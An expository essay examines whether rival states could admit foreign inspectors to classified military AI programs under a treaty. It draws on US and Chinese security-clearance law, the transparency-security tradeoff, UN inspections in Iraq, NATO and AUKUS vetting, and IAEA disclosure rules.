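# Whether foreign technical inspectors could be cleared to examine classified AI programs

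## What a security clearance is and what an AI inspector would need to see

A security clearance is a government's formal decision, after a background investigation, to trust a person with classified information up to a stated level. Governments clear their own officials, soldiers and contractors, and some allies recognize one another's clearances. The system was not designed for a treaty limiting advanced artificial intelligence (AI), under which a rival government would want inspectors it trusts to examine secret programs. Military and intelligence agencies run some of the AI that such a treaty would most need to cover, and they keep much of it secret.

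Suppose two rival states have agreed not to train AI models above a certain size, and an engineer from one comes to inspect the other's military data center. She wants to know how many chips the building holds and whether they are training a model that the treaty forbids. Her hosts fear that she will learn much more. She could estimate from the cooling plant how much computing power the armed forces have, and she might guess from a few file names which weapons or intelligence targets the machines serve. The floor plan would be useful to anyone who might later bomb the building. She, in turn, fears that her hosts may show her one hall while the forbidden training run continues in a building they never mentioned.

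### Three gates to a secret

A person needs three separate permissions to see a state secret, so even a sympathetic officer could not let an inspector in without them. The first, clearance, applies to the person. The United States, for example, sorts its secrets into three main levels, which the German broadcaster DW lists as confidential, secret and top secret. Someone with a secret clearance may see some secret files but no top secret ones. The second, need-to-know, requires that the person's duties call for the particular information. An analyst with a top secret clearance who tracks submarines has no claim on a cyber unit's files, and the unit's staff should refuse a request for them.

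Neither permission suits a host that wants to tell a visitor only one thing. For that, governments use a disclosure authorization, which permits the release of specified classified information to a specified foreign recipient without clearing that person for anything else. A defense ministry could authorize its officer to tell the engineer how many chips are in one hall. She would then have the number lawfully but would gain no right to see the hall next door.

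A state grants security clearances for its own secrets and for those an ally has entrusted to it. Another state need not honor a clearance unless the two have agreed to recognize each other's, as some allies have but these two rivals have not. Even if the engineer holds her own government's highest clearance, it would not help her here and might count against her, because it shows that the rival's security services trust her. To clear her itself, the host would have to investigate her background even though nearly all her records, relatives and employers are on the rival's territory, and national law may forbid clearing her anyway. The host can release a few selected facts to her under a disclosure authorization. Otherwise, the two governments must find an inspector whom the host will admit and whose findings her side will still believe.

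### What the secret programs contain

A classified AI program is AI development or use that a state keeps secret for military or intelligence reasons. In the United States, a good part of it now begins as a commercial product. On May 1, 2026, the Defense Department (which the present administration calls the War Department) announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to run their AI on its classified networks (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). According to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the AI is meant to combine data, improve commanders' grasp of a situation and support decisions in the field. The networks are at Impact Level 6, which handles information up to the secret level, and Impact Level 7, which handles more tightly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms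 to deploy AI on classified networks* (2026). The article also reported that it was unclear how the forces would use the new tools.

Some of the paperwork has since come out. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages that the news site The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed contracts worth up to $200 million each to build prototypes for uses ranging from warfighting to logistics and military intelligence. Those prototypes became the basis of the tools on the classified networks. Officials blacked out much of the text, but one legible request, described in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), was for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom declines an instruction.

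The contents of these networks also change fast. Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) that by September 2026 the department had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models after a dispute over contract terms. It had switched Maven, a military system that Palantir supplies, months earlier. An inspector's list of the models in use that spring would have been largely out of date by autumn.

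Outsiders learn about China's military AI mainly from purchasing notices. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024 for work on command, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts 2,857 AI-related contract awards in the same two years, won by 1,560 organizations. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, the PLA is testing AI for uses that include unmanned combat vehicles, ship tracking and target acquisition on land, at sea and in space.

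In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives gave further examples of what the PLA had sought to buy. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarizes them. In a July 10 notice, the PLA asked for a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek for a cyber range, a training ground for computer attack and defense, and wanted it to support "intelligent attack". In January it had sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen, the models of the Chinese company Alibaba. In May it asked for four Chinese model families that would run on an internal network with no internet connection.

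These notices record what the PLA wanted to buy, and it presumably kept its most sensitive work out of them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee, whose Republican chairmen were arguing for restrictions on Chinese models, identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. They put part of their report in a classified annex. The notices are better evidence of how ordinary the underlying models are. Airbnb told the same investigators that it runs customized Qwen models for customer support. Finding a copy of Qwen on a Chinese military server would therefore reveal almost nothing about its purpose. To learn that, an inspector would have to examine the data, the adaptations and the systems around it.

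### Four levels of inspection

How far in an inspector must go depends on the rule. The things an inspector could examine fall into four levels, beginning with the outside of the building and ending with the finished system at work:

1. buildings, power supply and chip counts;
2. records of what the chips ran;
3. model weights (the numerical values a model learns in training), code, data and test results;
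4. operational use in weapons or intelligence.

Much of the outermost level can be seen without a visit. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that data centers and their power sources are visible physical structures. A state can watch them through national technical means, which are the satellites, sensors and signals intelligence it uses to check a treaty without the other side's help. A visitor can also see what a satellite cannot, such as the number of chips in the building. That number is useful because computing power is finite. Harack, Trager and colleagues observe in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the more of a known stock of chips the declared activities account for, the less remains for forbidden ones. This reasoning fails if the inspected state has made chips in secret, and while a state can easily show that a declared data center exists, it can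 hardly show that there are no undeclared ones. A full count would also tell a rival where all the chips are, which armed forces that regard chips as a crucial part of their strength will not want.

Inspectors can count chips to estimate the most computing a state could have done, but they need usage records to learn what it actually did. Daley gives a deliberately demanding example in which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a specified quantity of computation. Laboratories and cloud operators would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly governed secretariat would compare these with chip inventories and ask for access where the two did not match. Records reveal less than the models themselves, though a sudden rise in activity on a military cluster might still show that an operation was under way. Harack and colleagues note that even analysts with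 substantial data on hardware use have great difficulty telling reliably what kind of work the chips were doing, whether or not anyone is trying to hide it.

Some rules concern what a model can do or what went into it, and logs of chip activity could not show whether a state had followed them. For example, Chinese military researchers have trained domestic systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). To check a ban on that practice, an inspector would need the training data or something close to it. A ban on a dangerous capability is even harder to check, because a state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but may have to hand over a great deal of varied evidence to prove that it lacks one. Leaks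 are also most damaging at this level of access, since anyone who copies the weights has the model.

Operational use is the innermost level. An inspector would need access to it to check a rule such as one requiring human approval for every strike. Harack and colleagues rate agreements regulating AI in weapons as verifiable only to a "very limited" degree today and to a "limited" one after five years of serious effort. They rate rules on computation in data centers as not verifiable today but verifiable after the same five years. A US contract dispute hints at the political difficulty. Vincent reports that Anthropic wanted contract safeguards against the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens or fully autonomous lethal weapons, and that the Defense Department rejected them, saying it must be able to use the software for all lawful purposes. Since the department rejected these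 limits from a domestic supplier, it is unlikely to invite a foreign engineer to check them.

### The transparency-security tradeoff

The officer's fear and the engineer's fear are both examples of what *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) calls the transparency-security tradeoff. Access good enough to show compliance may also expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit. The paper starts from a puzzle about arms races, which people commonly explain by the fear of secret cheating. A state can remove that fear by letting the other side inspect, and both would save money under a limit that both could check, so something must make inspection itself unacceptable.

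Their model has two states. One could arm in secret. The other watches, and may offer a deal or else respond with a costly step such as war or an arms build-up of its own. In each period the first state may pay a cost *k* to try for new weapons, and the attempt succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state still detects it with probability τ. With the doors closed to inspectors, a deal can hold only if

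δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

*S* is the surplus from the deal, the value left after each side gets what it would have if the deal broke down. *G* is what new weapons would be worth to the arming state beyond what it gets in that breakdown, and δ discounts the future. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the reward a state loses by cheating, multiplied by the chance of being caught, either because the weapon appears or because someone notices the effort to build it.

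For illustration, suppose λ is 0.1, *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1, with no discounting. The temptation is then 4. If spies catch one failed attempt in five, the left side is only 2.8, so no deal survives. If inspectors raised that rate to nine in ten and nothing else changed, the left side would rise to 9.1 and the deal would hold comfortably.

But in the model, monitoring can also shift the expected outcome of a conflict in favor of the state doing the monitoring. If the shift is large enough, that state does better by breaking the deal and using what it has learned. The other state foresees this and refuses to be monitored. When the tradeoff is severe, no level of access is both informative enough for one side and safe enough for the other.

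Coe and Vaynman look for this pattern in three historical settings, which by their estimate account for almost 40% of all global arming in the past two centuries. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. As a result, the inspections never reassured anyone. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections because it feared Germany. The most successful agreement of the time limited only large warships, which governments could count through ordinary espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered only arms that each superpower could monitor for itself, and the two accepted inspections in the rare cases where they judged that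 these would reveal little.

Others put more weight on politics. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay written with James McKeon, argues that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, both domestic and international. Daley's account of the 1963 test-ban talks supports this view. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. These figures reflected how much doubt each government would accept, not seismologists' calculations. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive checks. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents of arms control have such strong arguments because the tradeoff keeps both sides from accepting inspections strict enough to satisfy those opponents. An inspection method that leaks less information should make new agreements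 possible if leaks are the main obstacle, but it may not if the main obstacle is distrust.

According to Harack and colleagues, the severity of the tradeoff depends on how sensitive the information is, how much a check reveals beyond the fact of compliance, and what the rival's intelligence services can find out on their own. A check might involve no tradeoff at all if it revealed only compliance, or if the rival's spies already knew anything else it could reveal.

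Managed access, the traditional way to narrow what a visitor learns, means inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. Hosts would drape the racks the inspector had not asked to see and lead her along a marked path to the ones she had. These limits may become less effective as AI improves. Daley warns that better AI analysis raises both the odds of catching a violation and the amount an inspector can infer from the same evidence. Records that two governments thought harmless when they signed an agreement could therefore reveal much more a few years later.

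### Who could do the inspecting

No AI treaty with inspectors exists, and the 2026 talks between the United States and China have not produced one. The evidence has to come from security law, technical work on checking AI, and older arms control. On the last of these, Panda separates two practices that writers on AI often confuse. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that civilian nuclear programs remain civilian. Arms control between states deals with weapons that the parties openly possess but whose details they would rather hide, and classified AI programs have more in common with those weapons.

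Rivals might try any of four arrangements. Inspectors could come from allied states and hold clearances under agreements such as those of NATO or AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. A neutral inspector would be a national of neither rival, sent by a third state or employed by an international body. A host-national inspector would be a citizen of the inspected state who holds that state's clearance and inspects on behalf of an international body. Automated inspection would use agreed hardware and software to run the checks and give the inspecting state only the result, not the data behind it. Sceptics hold that no state can ever clear a rival's inspectors for programs that matter. Whether any arrangement could work depends on how much of a program an inspector must see and whose findings a rival would believe.

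## The view that a rival's inspectors can never be cleared

Current law supports the sceptics. The United States gives clearances only to its own citizens, with one narrow exception for foreigners, and China's rules are vaguer but have much the same effect. Laws can change, though, and the sceptics have a better argument based on the purpose of a clearance. A government vets people to find out whether they will be loyal to the state that owns the secret, and a rival's official is already known to be loyal to another state.

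### What US and Chinese law allow

President Bill Clinton set the basic US rule in 1995 with Executive Order 12968, which still underlies the current regulations. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Access to Classified Information*, limits eligibility to US citizens whose history "affirmatively indicates loyalty to the United States" and who are free of "conflicting allegiances and potential for coercion". Officials must resolve any doubt in favor of national security. *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's guidance for contractors, states, "Non-U.S. citizens do not qualify for a security clearance."

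The order does let an agency admit a foreigner with special expertise to a particular project, under a permit called a Limited Access Authorization (LAA). Section 117.10 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, part of the eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), sets the current terms for contractors. An agency may issue an LAA only in "rare circumstances", to someone with "unique or unusual skills or expertise that is urgently needed" for a specific government contract, and only if no suitable American is readily available. The holder may not see Top Secret material, intelligence information, or Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets. Under the executive order, investigators must be able to cover the past ten years of the person's life. DCSA cancels the permit when the project ends and treats any access beyond the permit's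 limits as a compromise of classified information.

A treaty inspector would fail most of these conditions. She would not be working on an American contract, and many Americans would be able to count the chips instead. A Defense Department checklist, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Foreign National System Access* (2025), also limits LAAs to people "not representing a foreign government or other entity". On its face, that wording would exclude an employee of an international body as well as a rival's official. An LAA also covers only information that the United States has already judged releasable to the holder's own country, so a Chinese engineer with one could see only what Washington had already decided China may have.

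The rule for intelligence work is even stricter. US agencies keep their most sensitive intelligence, called sensitive compartmented information, in compartments that are each open only to people the agency has specifically admitted. The standing rule from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *Intelligence Community Directive 704* (2008), requires anyone admitted to be a US citizen and "unquestionably loyal to the United States". It also excludes anyone whose close family a foreign power could pressure. Only the Director of National Intelligence or a designee can waive the citizenship requirement, and only after receiving a letter that shows a compelling need.

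Even the tests for AI models may be secret. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2026 calls for a classified benchmarking process to measure models' cyber abilities and identify which models the government's framework covers. An inspector checking a model's score might need access to the test as well as the model.

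China revised its Law on Guarding State Secrets in February 2024. LexisNexis' English translation, *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), includes among state secrets those concerning "the building of national defense and activities of the armed forces". The full Chinese text, Xinhua's *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法* (2024), requires people in secret posts to pass vetting and have good political character. It leaves the detailed rules for the PLA to the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. Under another article of the law, officials must guard against leaks that arise when someone combines separate pieces of data. An inspector collecting power readings and chip logs from several sites would be combining data in this way.

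Chinese law has become less specific about foreigners' access to state secrets. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), published by a website that follows China's legislature, compares the old and new versions. The 2010 version named the authorities that had to approve any release of secrets to foreign partners or foreign staff, and it required a secrecy agreement. The 2024 version refers officials to the relevant state rules. Some of those rules appear in the State Council's implementing regulations, *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法实施条例* (2024), which require a review and a signed agreement before foreigners receive secrets. Staff who do classified work at companies and public institutions must be Chinese nationals unless the state provides otherwise.

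The legal barriers are only part of the sceptics' case, and two governments that wanted a treaty could remove them with some redrafting. A US president can amend the executive order without Congress, and agency heads can already depart from its terms for foreigners when substantial national security interests call for it. China's leaders would only need to write a new state rule.

### Why vetting cannot work on a rival's official

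Suppose that the United States and China sign a treaty, and an American engineer visits a PLA data center to count chips. Chinese vetting officers would normally try to learn whether a candidate might pass secrets to a foreign government, but they already know that a foreign government sent her and expects a report. The implementing regulations also require a candidate's former employers, schools and local officials to help with the vetting, but hers are all in America.

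Executive Order 12968 offers a way around that last problem, though one better suited to allies than to rivals. It authorizes US agencies, including the FBI, to carry out background checks inside the United States at a foreign government's request, if the person consents. Beijing would have to rely on the FBI's findings about an American inspector.

If the engineer somehow convinced Chinese officials that she was loyal to China and passed the vetting, Washington would have every reason to stop believing her reports. A clearance for a rival's inspector is therefore close to a contradiction, because it requires her to be loyal to the country she is inspecting.

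The host could rely on a foreign inspector's discretion, without her loyalty, only for things that her government had no great wish to know. Most accountants keep quiet about the books of firms to which they owe no loyalty, but a firm can sue its accountant, just as a state can imprison a cleared citizen who leaks. Arms control treaties usually give inspectors some form of diplomatic immunity, and the inspector would go home to a government that wanted to hear everything.

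### Espionage among the UN inspectors in Iraq

Sceptics can also point to a case in which inspection and espionage overlapped. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its experts and supplied intelligence it depended on, including photographs from American U-2 aircraft. When Iraqi units moved files and equipment out of buildings just before inspectors arrived, UNSCOM began listening to those units' radio traffic, using foreign equipment and codebreakers.

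American newspapers reported in early 1999 that US intelligence had gone further, hiding antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras and using them to intercept Iraqi military communications without the commission's knowledge. American officials defended the eavesdropping, saying it helped UNSCOM's work.

That defense was partly true, which makes the case more troubling. The Iraqi security organizations that hid material from the inspectors also guarded Saddam Hussein. Anyone who learned how they moved documents would learn something about how they moved the president, whom the United States wanted to overthrow. An honest inspector would therefore have needed many of the same recordings as a spy.

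UNSCOM withdrew its staff in December 1998, shortly before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq, and the targets included bases of those same security organizations. Iraq refused to let UNSCOM return. A year later the Security Council replaced it with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees rather than staff on loan from governments. Its chairman, Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence agencies but would not give them inspection findings in return. Even so, UN weapons inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002, so for almost four years governments that believed Iraq was rearming had no inspectors there who could have shown them otherwise.

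Iraq was a defeated country under inspections that the Security Council had imposed, and the United States had little to fear from it in return. Two rivals inspecting each other would each have something to lose by cheating. Blix's reforms also suggest that an inspectorate can keep its distance from the governments that help it. But vetting individual inspectors would not have prevented the spying in Iraq, because the antennas were in the equipment and many of the inspectors did not know about them. An AI inspectorate would depend on its equipment at least as much.

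### Technology with too many uses

The problem in the Iraqi case arose because two secrets happened to be in the same place. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that some technologies regularly have this problem because armed forces use them for so many things. They examined 24 weapon technologies and 29 episodes in which states did or did not limit them, and sorted the technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more integrated a technology is, the more an inspector may learn about matters outside the treaty.

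| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognize** | Long-range missiles since 1970: limits with various forms of monitoring | Warships, aircraft, artillery: limits that states checked from a distance or with restricted visits |
| **Military use hard to recognize** | Nuclear technology: limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

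States can tolerate either difficulty alone. A uranium enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel looks much like one that makes bomb material, so inspectors need to go inside, but they learn little there about the host's tanks or submarines. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but they raised no security concerns beyond the nuclear program. Warships present the opposite difficulty. Inspectors would learn a great deal from touring a naval dockyard, but governments can recognize a battleship without sending inspectors.

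Vaynman and Volpe call the remaining combination the "dead zone", and satellites moved into it during the Cold War. Early satellites had few uses, and American analysts could tell a scientific one from a weapon. In 1967 the superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, with no provision for inspections. By the late 1970s, satellites served conventional forces and commercial customers, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to ban the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon. Three rounds of talks on such weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. American officials accepted that on-site inspections could settle some doubts about a spacecraft's purpose, but judged the disclosures too dangerous.

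The two authors expect AI to end up in the dead zone as well, and the PLA's interest in the Qwen models that Airbnb also runs is consistent with that. But their forecast is an extrapolation, because the 24 technologies do not include AI. The authors counted only weapons and the platforms that carry them, and left out technologies that merely enable or improve weapons. They also set politics aside to isolate the effect of technology.

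The first property the sceptics cite also matters less for some rules than for others. A treaty that capped every training run would not require inspectors to tell civilian runs from military ones, because any run above the cap would break the rule. They would need to know only how much computation took place. Integration would remain a problem, since the machines doing the training may sit beside others that serve weapons or intelligence. For a rule against particular military uses, the sceptics can rely on both properties.

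### Access without a clearance

The main reply to the sceptics is that nearly everything they say about clearances is right, but an inspector does not need one. Section 117.2 of the eCFR contractor rule expressly leaves US agencies free to give access to any individual they designate. During the Cold War, the superpowers also admitted each other's uncleared inspectors to missile sites. The closest model in current US practice is civilian nuclear power, where companies must show some classified material to International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors.

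The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, set out the procedure in section 95.36 of title 10 of the federal code, NRC's *Access by representatives of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. It works as follows:

1. The NRC issues a written disclosure authorization. This confirms that a particular person represents the IAEA and may make visits under an existing agreement with the United States.
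2. The inspector presents her credentials at the plant, and the company must then let her see classified information relevant to the inspection. Relevance depends on what other NRC rules entitle an inspector to see.
3. The company may give her copies of classified documents if they bear a marking for release to the IAEA.
4. The company keeps a record of every document released, with the date, for five years.

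The rule requires no background investigation, sets no nationality test and does not cap access at Secret. The inspector's right to see a document comes from the agreement and her position in the inspectorate, so the government need not assess her loyalty. The company must also admit her. Representatives under other international agreements get no access unless their own agreement provides for it.

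An AI treaty could borrow most of this. A defense ministry could mark the chip inventory of a classified hall for release to the treaty body. It could do the same with a month's usage records, perhaps after removing users' names. Both kinds of information fit in a document, and the host can judge in advance how much harm releasing each would do.

The procedure would be much less useful for model weights. A release marking on the file would not protect them, since anyone with a copy of the weights has the model. An inspector might read test results on the premises without taking them away. Giving inspectors access to the operational use of AI in weapons and intelligence would be harder still, and here the nuclear rule supports the sceptics. A disclosure authorization under section 95.36 never covers Restricted Data. American officials could share other information generously because it did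 not include the weapons secrets, but an AI treaty would require access to some of the military programs themselves.

The stakes in the nuclear case were also unusually low. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the United States to have nuclear weapons, so inspectors at an American fuel plant could not have caught it breaking a promise not to build them. Washington accepted IAEA inspection of some civilian plants voluntarily, largely to reassure other countries that they were not bearing the burden of inspection alone. Inspectors under an AI treaty would be looking for violations, so the host would have much more reason to argue over which documents were relevant.

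US officials apply a general test before they share military information abroad. The Defense Security Cooperation University's textbook chapter *Technology Transfer, Disclosure, Export Controls, and International Programs Security* (2024) reduces it to two conditions: access must serve American interests, and the recipient must be able and willing to protect what it receives. An international secretariat might satisfy both. A rival government cannot meet the second in any useful sense, since it is usually the party from which the United States is protecting the information. Direct disclosure to a rival therefore makes sense only for facts that the host can accept the rival knowing. Those facts may be enough to check a limit on the number of chips. The sceptic is probably right that a rival's inspectors can never be cleared, but they might still be shown some facts.

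### Relying on intelligence instead

Sceptics who reject inspectors can still accept agreements, usually ones verified by national technical means. The historical record gives them some support. Vaynman and Volpe count eight technologies with many uses that states limited without any cooperative monitoring, including modern firearms and the warships covered by the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930. The nearest AI equivalent would be a limit on very large data centers, though it would not restrict what happened inside them.

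Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behavior instead of capabilities when a technology lies in the dead zone. States would agree not to do certain things with AI, such as attacking one another's power grids, and would watch for the effects, so nobody would have to open a classified program. They acknowledge that a state could respond only after the damage had been done. That may be tolerable for a single cyberattack, but it is a poor way to enforce a limit on training, because the danger might lie in the finished model and the first visible effect might come too late.

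The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows the danger of going without inspectors. It banned biological weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. Western intelligence agencies suspected a violation, but they grasped its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the program, defected to Britain in 1989.

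## Reciprocal clearance between allies: NATO and AUKUS

Each allied government investigates its own citizens and the others accept the results, so none has to vet foreigners. This works because an engineer who is loyal to one ally is unlikely to want to harm another. NATO's 32 members run the largest such system, which covers most kinds of military secrets. AUKUS has only three members, but its rules protect submarine reactor designs, which the United States had previously shared only with Britain.

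### How NATO members vouch for one another

NATO's *Directive on Personnel Security* (2020) sets the minimum that every member must do. Suppose a Dutch engineer is about to join a NATO team that tests AI software, and the job involves information marked NATO SECRET. She would go through these steps:

1. The Dutch security authority investigates her. She fills in a questionnaire, and officials confirm her identity and nationality and search police and security records. Their inquiries must go back at least five years, or to her 18th birthday if that is more recent.
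2. Officials compare the results with a list of warning signs that all members share. It includes espionage, contact with hostile intelligence services, serious debt, lies on the form and relatives through whom a foreign power could put pressure on her.
3. The Dutch authority confirms the clearance to the NATO office through official channels. She may carry the certificate herself only in exceptional circumstances.
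4. The office briefs her on her duties, she acknowledges them in writing, and her managers limit her to what the job requires.
5. The clearance expires after ten years at most. If the Dutch withdraw it earlier, they must tell everyone who received the confirmation, and the office must shut her out.

When a Dutch inspector needs clearance for COSMIC TOP SECRET, NATO's highest level, Dutch officials normally investigate the past ten years. They also look into her finances, education and past jobs and interview people who know her. If she spent part of those ten years in Canada, they can ask the Canadians to check their records. The clearance lasts at most seven years.

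When one NATO member clears an official, none of the other 31 investigates her again, so one country's mistake can expose them all. In 2009 an Estonian court convicted Herman Simm, a former head of security at the defense ministry, of passing NATO secrets to Russia. His department had handled the clearances of other Estonians.

Dual nationality does not automatically disqualify someone from clearance. NATO asks governments to pay special attention to a citizen who also holds, for example, Chinese nationality, but they may clear her if they see no conflict of loyalty.

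People with no NATO nationality can get in by two narrow routes. The first is for foreigners who serve as full members of an ally's armed forces or civil service, such as an Australian officer in a British unit. Britain could give him NATO secrets for a particular mission on four conditions:

- Britain is willing to share its own secrets of the same kind and level with Australia.
- His vetting was as rigorous as a NATO citizen's.
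- Britain has enough legal control over him to punish him for a leak.
- He sees nothing in NATO's special categories, which include nuclear information.

The second route allows a NATO office to show even COSMIC TOP SECRET material to an interpreter who has no clearance and comes from outside the alliance, if the work needs a native speaker and cannot go ahead without her. A senior official must justify the decision in writing, and the interpreter may see only specific items. Need alone is enough to give her access, though she works for NATO and does not report to another government.

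A Chinese inspector could not get clearance through NATO or AUKUS. No NATO member would share comparable secrets with China, and a country that gave her the immunity inspectors usually have could not prosecute her for leaking secrets.

### Agreements between two governments

Outside NATO, states make similar arrangements in pairs. In a typical bilateral security agreement, each state promises to protect the other's secrets about as well as its own, not to share them with a third country without permission, and to accept the other's clearances. Without such an agreement, a vetting office may refuse to start. The UK government's *Vetting process for accessing International Classified Information* (2021) allows officials to vet someone for foreign or international secrets only under an existing agreement or understanding with the partner. It estimates that clearance takes about a month for levels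 up to Secret and three to six months for Top Secret.

Under the same rules, British officials could vet an international AI inspectorate's British staff once it had a security agreement with Britain. They could not vet its Brazilian staff, for example, because Britain considers foreigners for international clearances only if they work for a UK-based contractor on a NATO contract and have lived in Britain for the past five years. The inspectorate would therefore need a separate agreement with each country whose citizens it wanted cleared.

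Political quarrels can also threaten these agreements. In August 2019, during a dispute over trade and wartime history, South Korea announced that it would end its military intelligence agreement with Japan, like itself a close ally of the United States. It suspended the decision in November, hours before the agreement was due to lapse.

### AUKUS and the submarine secrets

Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS on September 15, 2021, to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines. They signed an information agreement that November. It took effect on February 8, 2022, less than five months after the announcement, and gave Australia legal access to some of the most closely held technology in the American armed forces.

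The UK government's *Agreement for the Exchange of Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information* (2021) limits access to people who need the information for official duties and whom the government providing access has cleared after an investigation. Rank or a general clearance alone is not enough. That government uses its own criteria but must show them to the other two. Before an American engineer visits an Australian shipyard, the US government sends a letter giving her name, date and place of birth, citizenship, position and clearance, and describing how thoroughly it investigated her.

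The three AUKUS governments may not pass one another's information to other countries, international bodies or anyone who is not a citizen of one of the three. Australia also needs consent before it can give American information to a British citizen. The government that supplies the information can limit which kinds of people may see it. The parties let one another's security staff visit to check how their agencies protect the information.

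A second agreement, which the three signed on August 5, 2024, has since replaced the first, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *International agreements*. It allows Britain and the United States to transfer reactors and fuel as well as information. The first agreement was a stopgap that could last only until the end of 2025, but the second runs to the end of 2075. The UK government's *Agreement for Cooperation Related to Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2024) also changed who may see the secrets:

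- The three governments can now admit outsiders if they all agree in writing. The 2021 text made no exceptions.
- A person needs both a security clearance and a separate decision on access to submarine information. The government receiving the information makes that decision, but the one providing access must also be satisfied that it will do no harm.
- The parties must keep reactor secrets from the IAEA, although they must ensure that Australia can give the agency whatever other information and access it needs.

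The IAEA rule is the closest parallel to inspecting secret AI. The submarines will run on highly enriched uranium, which could also be used in a bomb, and Australia has promised never to build one. The IAEA has to confirm that none of the uranium goes missing, but the three allies, who trust one another with the reactor designs, have agreed not to show them to its inspectors. Australia will receive the fuel inside welded reactor units that never need refueling. It must settle the inspection terms with the IAEA before any of the fuel arrives, and Britain and the United States must agree that the terms protect the secrets. If this works, inspectors will be able to account for the uranium without knowing the reactor's design.

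### How far allied cooperation covers AI

AI falls under AUKUS's second program, Pillar II, which covers advanced military technology, and not under the submarine agreements. In April 2023 the three countries' forces flew a mixed group of drones over England to find and track military vehicles. They exchanged AI models during the trial and retrained some in flight. *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the three countries were testing autonomous and crewed vessels together off southern California in October 2026.

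Britain and the United States have also announced a separate partnership on military AI and autonomy between the British defense ministry's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Pentagon's chief AI office, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). They plan to develop systems that both forces can use, including some to protect critical infrastructure. The results so far are modest. *AUKUS Turns Five* (Edel, 2026) compares the partnership to scaffolding that has not yet been shown to bear weight. ASPI's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026) likewise credits it with useful mechanisms for cooperation but argues that it must now produce results.

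Civilian agencies have done the work that most resembles inspection. The British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, agreed in April 2024 to work together. They published joint evaluations of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union, but not China, launched a network of such institutes in San Francisco and tried out joint tests.

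Staff from two governments therefore already know how to test the same model and agree on a report. But the companies had volunteered commercial products, and the testers were measuring what the models could do, not whether a government had kept a promise. No military had to open a secret program to them.

### The case for an allied inspectorate

An inspectorate built on these agreements could start work sooner than any of the alternatives, because it could use existing vetting standards, forms and secure channels and recruit people who already hold clearances. AUKUS has shown how fast governments can extend the arrangements when they want to. Australia gained access to naval nuclear propulsion information within months, even though it had no nuclear-powered submarines and no nuclear power industry.

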